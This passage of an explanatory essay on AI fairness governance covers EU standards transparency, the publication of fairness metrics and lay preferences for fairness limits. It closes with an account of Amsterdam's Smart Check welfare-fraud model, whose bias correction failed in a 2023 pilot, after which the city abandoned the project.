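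The best defence of the standards bodies is that outsiders can influence the text. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any interested party in a CEN-CENELEC member country can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, without belonging to a standards organisation. Davis and Schmidt themselves acknowledge that experts can revise standards faster than legislators can revise a law, and that standards give providers legal certainty.

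People who can comment on a draft still may not see how it was written. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about secrecy in the development of AI standards. The Commission had told the group that it wasn't responsible for the process or its outcomes, but the Ombudsman found this hard to reconcile with recent case law. In November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

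Companies can argue for keeping the profiles private because test files may reveal trade secrets. In its sample report, AI Verify Foundation similarly lets companies group influential features into broader categories if publishing them would compromise intellectual property. Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason to withhold a model's inputs or code, but a weak one for withholding the metric, the tolerance and the result, which reveal little about how the model works. New York City already makes employers publish impact ratios for their hiring tools.

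The defence of self-assessment is stronger. Outside audits cost money, qualified auditors are scarce, and authorities can demand the technical file later. But a later inspection helps only if someone has a reason to request it, so publishing a short summary of each profile would make self-assessment easier to trust.

### What people without AI expertise chose

The people a model affects may also want different limits on unfairness. Luo and colleagues asked 26 participants to choose attributes, match a metric to each and say how much unfairness they would accept. The participants chose attributes well beyond the legally protected ones and tailored the metrics to the context, and some preferred to design their own metrics. Their limits varied but were stricter than those experts commonly use.

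Experts, by contrast, often apply the same metric to every attribute. Nearly half of studies on reducing unfairness rely on a single metric, according to a survey that Luo and colleagues cite. Common limits are an impact ratio of at least 0.8 or a difference of up to 10 percentage points between groups. If the lender applied the second limit to true positive rates, its 10-point gap would just pass.

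The participants set their stricter limits without having to pay for defaults or collect more data, and strict limits on several metrics can conflict, so the study doesn't show that experts are too lenient. Still, a company that picks a looser limit than its customers would accept should be able to explain why. AI Verify's checklist includes consulting affected communities about the definition of fairness, and the fictional company in the sample report answered that it had not done this.

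### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took most of these steps with a real system, which it then abandoned. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun reported this in *MIT Technology Review* in June 2025, after an investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

The city wanted a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications that might contain significant errors or fraud. Flagged applications would go to an investigator. Officials hoped the model would be fairer and more accurate than the caseworkers who had previously decided which applications to investigate. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

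An investigation is intrusive, and an applicant who has made no significant error gains nothing from it. The city therefore wanted the burden of wrongful investigations to fall evenly on different groups, so it compared how often the model wrongly flagged people in each group. This comparison is close to the branch of the Aequitas tree that covers punitive outputs and people who should not be flagged.

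**The measured bias.** The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals, even though nationality wasn't an input.

To correct the bias, the developers reweighted the training data. Among past cases in which investigators had found errors, they gave less weight to those of applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those of applicants with a Western one. In tests on existing data, the new version wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at about the same rate.

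In 2023 the city piloted Smart Check on about 1,600 new applications over three months. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did, without being much better at finding the applications that needed investigation.

The reversal may have occurred because new applicants differed from the people in the old investigations, whom caseworkers had selected for scrutiny. Chance could also account for part of the gap, since the model flagged only some of the 1,600 applicants. Either way, the correction worked on the test data but not on the people it was meant for. This is a strong argument against the draft European standard's decision to make the testing of real-world outcomes optional.

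In November 2023 the city stopped the project after spending about €500,000 on it. The city had defined fairness in advance, so it could hardly switch to a more flattering metric and present the pilot as a success.

Some critics never thought the choice of metric was the main question. The city's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, opposed the system before the pilot began and objected to using an algorithm to treat applicants as possible fraudsters. Equal rates of wrongful flags wouldn't have answered that objection. Stopping the project didn't solve the city's original problem either, because caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, and they could be biased too.
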